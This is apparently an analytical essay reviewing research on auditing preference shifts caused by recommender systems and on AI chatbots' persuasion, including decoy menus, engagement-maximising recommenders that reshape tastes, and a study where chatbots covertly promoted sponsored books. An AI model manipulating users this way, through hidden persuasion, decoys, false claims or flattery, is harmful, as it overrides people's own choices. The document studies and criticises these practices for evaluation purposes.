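Carroll and colleagues call the changes under the random recommender "natural preference shifts". Ideally, these would be the changes people would undergo if they could see and consider everything on offer. Random slates are a practical substitute, but they also influence preferences. If most of the catalogue is celebrity gossip, random slates will mostly contain gossip too, and any taste for gossip they create will count as natural.

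The method represents items and preferences as vectors, and the value of an item to a user is the product of the two. The distance is the average, summed over time, of

x_t · u_t − x_t · v_t,

where x_t is the item she picks under the new recommender, u_t is her preferences at that point, and v_t is what her preferences would have been under the random one. It is large when she enjoys things that she would not otherwise have enjoyed.

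This distance can miss real changes. In the simulations, items and preferences are directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a user's preferences point to 60° but would have pointed to 120° under the random recommender. If she picks items at 90°, those items have the same value under both preferences, so the distance is zero.

### What the simulations found

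Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. These users started with preferences around 130° and tended to adopt preferences that suited the slates they expected to see. They also chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80°, and less randomly still near 270°. Since users who choose less randomly get more value from what they pick, a recommender could raise engagement by moving their preferences to 270°. With random slates, their preferences mostly drifted towards 80° instead.

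The table gives the total value of what users picked, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Users' current preferences | Their initial preferences | Their natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises value of the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises value over the whole sequence | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Also rewarded for value under initial and natural preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

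The recommender that planned over the whole sequence scored best when judged by the preferences it had produced in people and worst when judged by the preferences they would have had without it. Adding the other two sets of preferences to its goal removed most of this problem but somewhat reduced engagement.

These figures use the simulated users' true preferences. The network's estimates put the recommenders in the same order but overrated the one that planned ahead without a penalty, so an auditor relying on them would have identified the worse recommender but underestimated how bad it was. When that recommender had trained on users simulated by the network, the true value of its choices under natural preferences was −1.83, but the network estimated it at +1.48.

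Carroll and colleagues also tested the method with a choice model that had the wrong amount of noise at each point on the circle. The preference estimates were still nearly as good as those from an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change. Larger errors in the noise worsened both the estimates and the predictions of users' choices, so an analyst would see from the poor predictions that something was wrong.

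This test is narrower than it sounds. The wrong model was still a logit model, so it didn't test what happens when one item's presence changes the relative odds of choosing two others. According to the paper's appendix, the recommenders that generated the training data also picked slates at random, so menus had no relation to tastes that could mislead the network. The researchers acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can imply exactly the same choices. In their simulations, an assumption about the shape of those beliefs was enough to overcome this problem.

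### How a decoy becomes a preference shift

Suppose a site has tried two recommenders on travellers whose preferences never change. The first shows half of the travellers hotels X and Y every time, and they split evenly between the two. The second shows the other half X, Y and the decoy D every time, and 60 per cent choose X, 38 per cent Y and 2 per cent D.

The network must estimate a traveller's preferences before it receives her next list, but after the first round her history reveals which list that will be. If her history contains D, the logit model can match her choices only if X's utility is 0.46 above Y's, the same gap the Luce learner estimated. If it doesn't contain D, the two utilities must be equal. The estimates therefore imply that seeing D makes people prefer X to Y. A simulation of a recommender that always shows D would predict a preference shift of 0.46, although the true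 shift is zero.

Checking the predictions would not reveal the mistake. With a gap of 0.46 and a low enough utility for D, the logit model gives exactly 60, 38 and 2 per cent, and no other model could predict these choices better. The mistake would show if each traveller's list included D on some occasions and not on others, at random. No single gap between X and Y could then fit both lists, and a choice model with a menu effect would predict choices better.

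The method would also miss a real shift towards Y if D favoured X by the same amount.

### Why a change may not be wrong

Even an auditor who could measure preferences perfectly would have to decide which changes are objectionable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes this problem. In the usual model of an AI system's decisions, a Markov decision process, each action changes the state of the world with some probability and a fixed reward function scores the result. In the paper's version, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. The same action can therefore score differently under each cognitive state the person might come to have.

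They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could reach. In their example, Bob does not want a system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. If the system scores each showing by what Bob wants at the time, the first scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so the total is positive from the third showing onwards. By the original Bob's judgement, the system should not have shown him any.

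Most of us would side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a story with the same mathematical structure can lead to the opposite verdict. Suppose Bob dreads physiotherapy, and the system nags him into going until he is glad of it. Many people would approve of this change, but a measure of how much Bob changed can't distinguish the two cases, because their scores could be exactly the same.

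They compared eight goals that a designer might give the system and found a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| The person's at the end | Objections she made earlier count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The system may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help her to do better than that, and may still push her in another direction |
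| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait does well |
| That of one version of her, chosen by the designer | The designer has to decide which version is right |
| That of every version she could become, each of which must be at least as well off as if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

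The natural-shift standard from 2022 bases the system's goal on how the person would have developed without the system. A case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows its weakness. A man named Derek longs to be a poet, though he would hate the life. Without the system, he would keep longing to be one, so a system that served his natural preferences would encourage him to become a poet and make him miserable.

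Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how a person's reward function develops with the system and how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. The experiment with repeated probes and two randomly assigned kinds of list can detect something close to this, although showing people unpersonalised lists is not the same as doing nothing. To decide whether the influence was wrong, an auditor needs other evidence, such as whether the system deceived people and whether they had asked for its help in changing.

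### Is it manipulation to steer people with a menu?

A decoy that leaves people's preferences unchanged doesn't count as influence on their reward functions, but there is still a good case for calling it manipulation. A traveller who books X because of D may get a hotel that she ranks below Y. If the site had changed her preference, she would at least have got what she now wanted. The site may also have listed D purely for its effect on her, without expecting anyone to book it. If auditors counted only preference changes, companies would have a reason to use decoys instead.

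The main argument against calling this manipulation is that every menu steers people to some extent. One hotel has to come first, so a rule against all menu effects would forbid every list. The traveller could also still have booked Y. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) repeats the usual definition of a nudge as a design choice that steers decisions without restricting the options. Few people object when a canteen puts the fruit at the front. D might even be useful to the traveller if she learns from it what hotels on the edge of town usually cost. If she had no settled view on how to weigh price against location, it is unclear which choice the site diverted her from.

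That last point is strong for a traveller who wavers between X and Y, but not for one who picks Y from nearly every other list. Lists also aren't equally acceptable just because they all have effects. A site can sort hotels by price without knowing or caring whether this helps X. It seems reasonable to call a menu manipulative when a company chooses it because it draws people away from what they pick on most other menus, and when the effect depends on their not knowing this. An auditor should report manipulation separately from preference change, because removing the decoy may end the manipulation without reversing a change in preference.

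### Recent studies of AI influence

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared steering by placement with steering by persuasion. They secretly made a random fifth of the books in a catalogue of 5,495 "sponsored", then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from the catalogue. When sponsored books came near the top of the search results, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, which was not clearly more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. The figure was 26.8 per cent when a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 61.2 per cent when they told the chatbot to persuade people. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced this only to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. When they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, 40.7 per cent of people still chose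 a sponsored book, and only 15 per cent noticed any bias.

Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept it, with no clear difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. That inference seems too strong, because most people in every group gave up their book for a dollar. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group. Nobody chose from the catalogue again without the chatbot, so we can't tell whether anyone's taste in books had changed.

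A chatbot can also flatter people without pushing them further in the direction they already lean. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people worked through standard choice problems from economics and related fields. Some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some talked to one told to be more sycophantic, and the rest had no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot's replies were measurably sycophantic, but on average they brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together.

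Persuasion can also affect attitudes and actions differently. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, this raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But how much a version of the chatbot raised support for a petition correlated only weakly with how many signatures it won (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). The chatbots mainly changed the attitudes of people who had not supported the petition, but mainly won signatures from people who already had. A measure of preference shift could entirely miss the effect on existing supporters.

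*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how long such effects last. Talking to an AI moved people's views on British policy questions 12.9 points more than a neutral chat did, on a 100-point scale. When 2,782 people rated their views again five to ten months later, the effect was 1.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 3.3.

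In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than those who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered them a new chance to donate and could not detect an effect of either conversation. The estimated difference between the AI and fundraiser groups was then 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, down from nearly 15 pence.

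Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones in the policy conversations. This is a problem for any measure of preference change that excludes changes in belief. If a chatbot persuades someone with a false claim and she would change back on learning the truth, her preference has not changed, but she has good reason to complain.

Evidence on moral judgements is more limited. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that two weeks after a chatbot had argued for a position, people's judgements were still closer to that position than after a neutral chatbot (p = 0.043). That comparison involved about 45 people and excluded two outliers, so it needs repeating.

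In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human.

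Most of the gap between the groups seems to come from people who had just talked to a human, although the paper describes it as AI use increasing the demand for AI. By the paper's own counts, 68 per cent of the AI group and 62 per cent of the human group had chosen an AI before the conversation. Afterwards, the AI's share was about 2 percentage points higher in the AI group and about 17 points lower in the human group. This comparison is rough because the two questions differed slightly. People who had talked to an AI also rated its support more highly than they had expected to, so they may have learned something about AI without changing what they want from a listener.

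In a 28-day trial with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had people talk to ChatGPT every day. The share who would choose an AI for personal matters rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among those assigned personal topics and from 24.9 to 34.4 per cent among those free to discuss anything, but fell from 20.2 to 19.0 per cent among those assigned impersonal topics. The groups started far apart for a random assignment, perhaps because different kinds of people dropped out of each group. The analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers adjusted for people's initial answers. Since everyone used ChatGPT, the trial shows the effect of the topic, not the effect of using an AI.

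| What researchers measured | When | Who set the options | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of book | During the session | The shopping system | Other ways of promoting books |
| Choice of book or a dollar | Same session | Researchers | Other ways of promoting books |
| Standard choice problems | After the chat | Researchers | No chat |
| Signing a petition | Right after the chat | Researchers | Neutral chat |
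| Views on policy | 5 to 10 months later | Researchers (a rating) | Neutral chat |
| A new donation | About 4.5 months later | Researchers | Neutral chat, human fundraisers |
| Moral judgements | 2 weeks later | Researchers (a rating) | Neutral chatbot |
| AI or human for emotional support | Right after the chat | Researchers | Human partner |
| AI or human for personal matters | After 28 days of use | Researchers | Other topics |

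Only the donation study both had a comparison group and measured a real choice, made months later from options the AI had not selected. There is strong evidence that AI can change what people choose during or just after a conversation, but very little evidence that the change lasts.

### What an evaluator can conclude from logs

Outside evaluators can rarely run such experiments and may have only a company's records. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), which uses such records, notes that experiments can measure attitudes before and after a conversation and compare people under assigned conditions. Evaluators usually can't do either with ordinary logs.

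Complete logs are good evidence of what the system did. They can show how often the site listed D beside X, whether it did so mainly for travellers who had been leaning towards Y, and how often it asked people to reconsider. In the example with a second question, 24 of every 64 bookings of X would follow an initial choice of Y. An evaluator could see this only if the site kept every answer, not just the final bookings. Conduct like this can be objectionable even if it changes no one's preferences.

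To measure the menus' effect, an evaluator needs some menus that the site assigned at random with known probabilities. Logs of those menus can show how D changed people's immediate choices. If the site also offered a random sample of users the same short list in January and June, the logs can show whether choices from it changed. But if everyone used the site in between, the logs can't show whether the site caused the change. Wang's bounds can't replace random menus here because they assume that rankings are fixed.

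She can also apply the method from 2022 if she states that the result depends on its choice model. It would be sensible to run it once with a logit model and once with a model that allows for decoys. If the two predict choices equally well but give different estimates of the preference shift, she can't tell from the logs which estimate is right. To estimate natural shifts, she also needs records of users who received random or nearly random slates. Without them, the baseline is a guess about people unlike any in the network's training data.

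Reading an AI's conversations cannot replace measuring their effects on people's choices, because the AI's replies can be sycophantic without pushing opposing choices further apart. Steady choice frequencies do not rule out manipulation either, because a decoy option can offset a change in preferences, and opposite changes in different people can cancel out.

An evaluator could use the booking site's logs to show that X's share rose after the site began to list D, but not to determine whether the site had made travellers prefer X.
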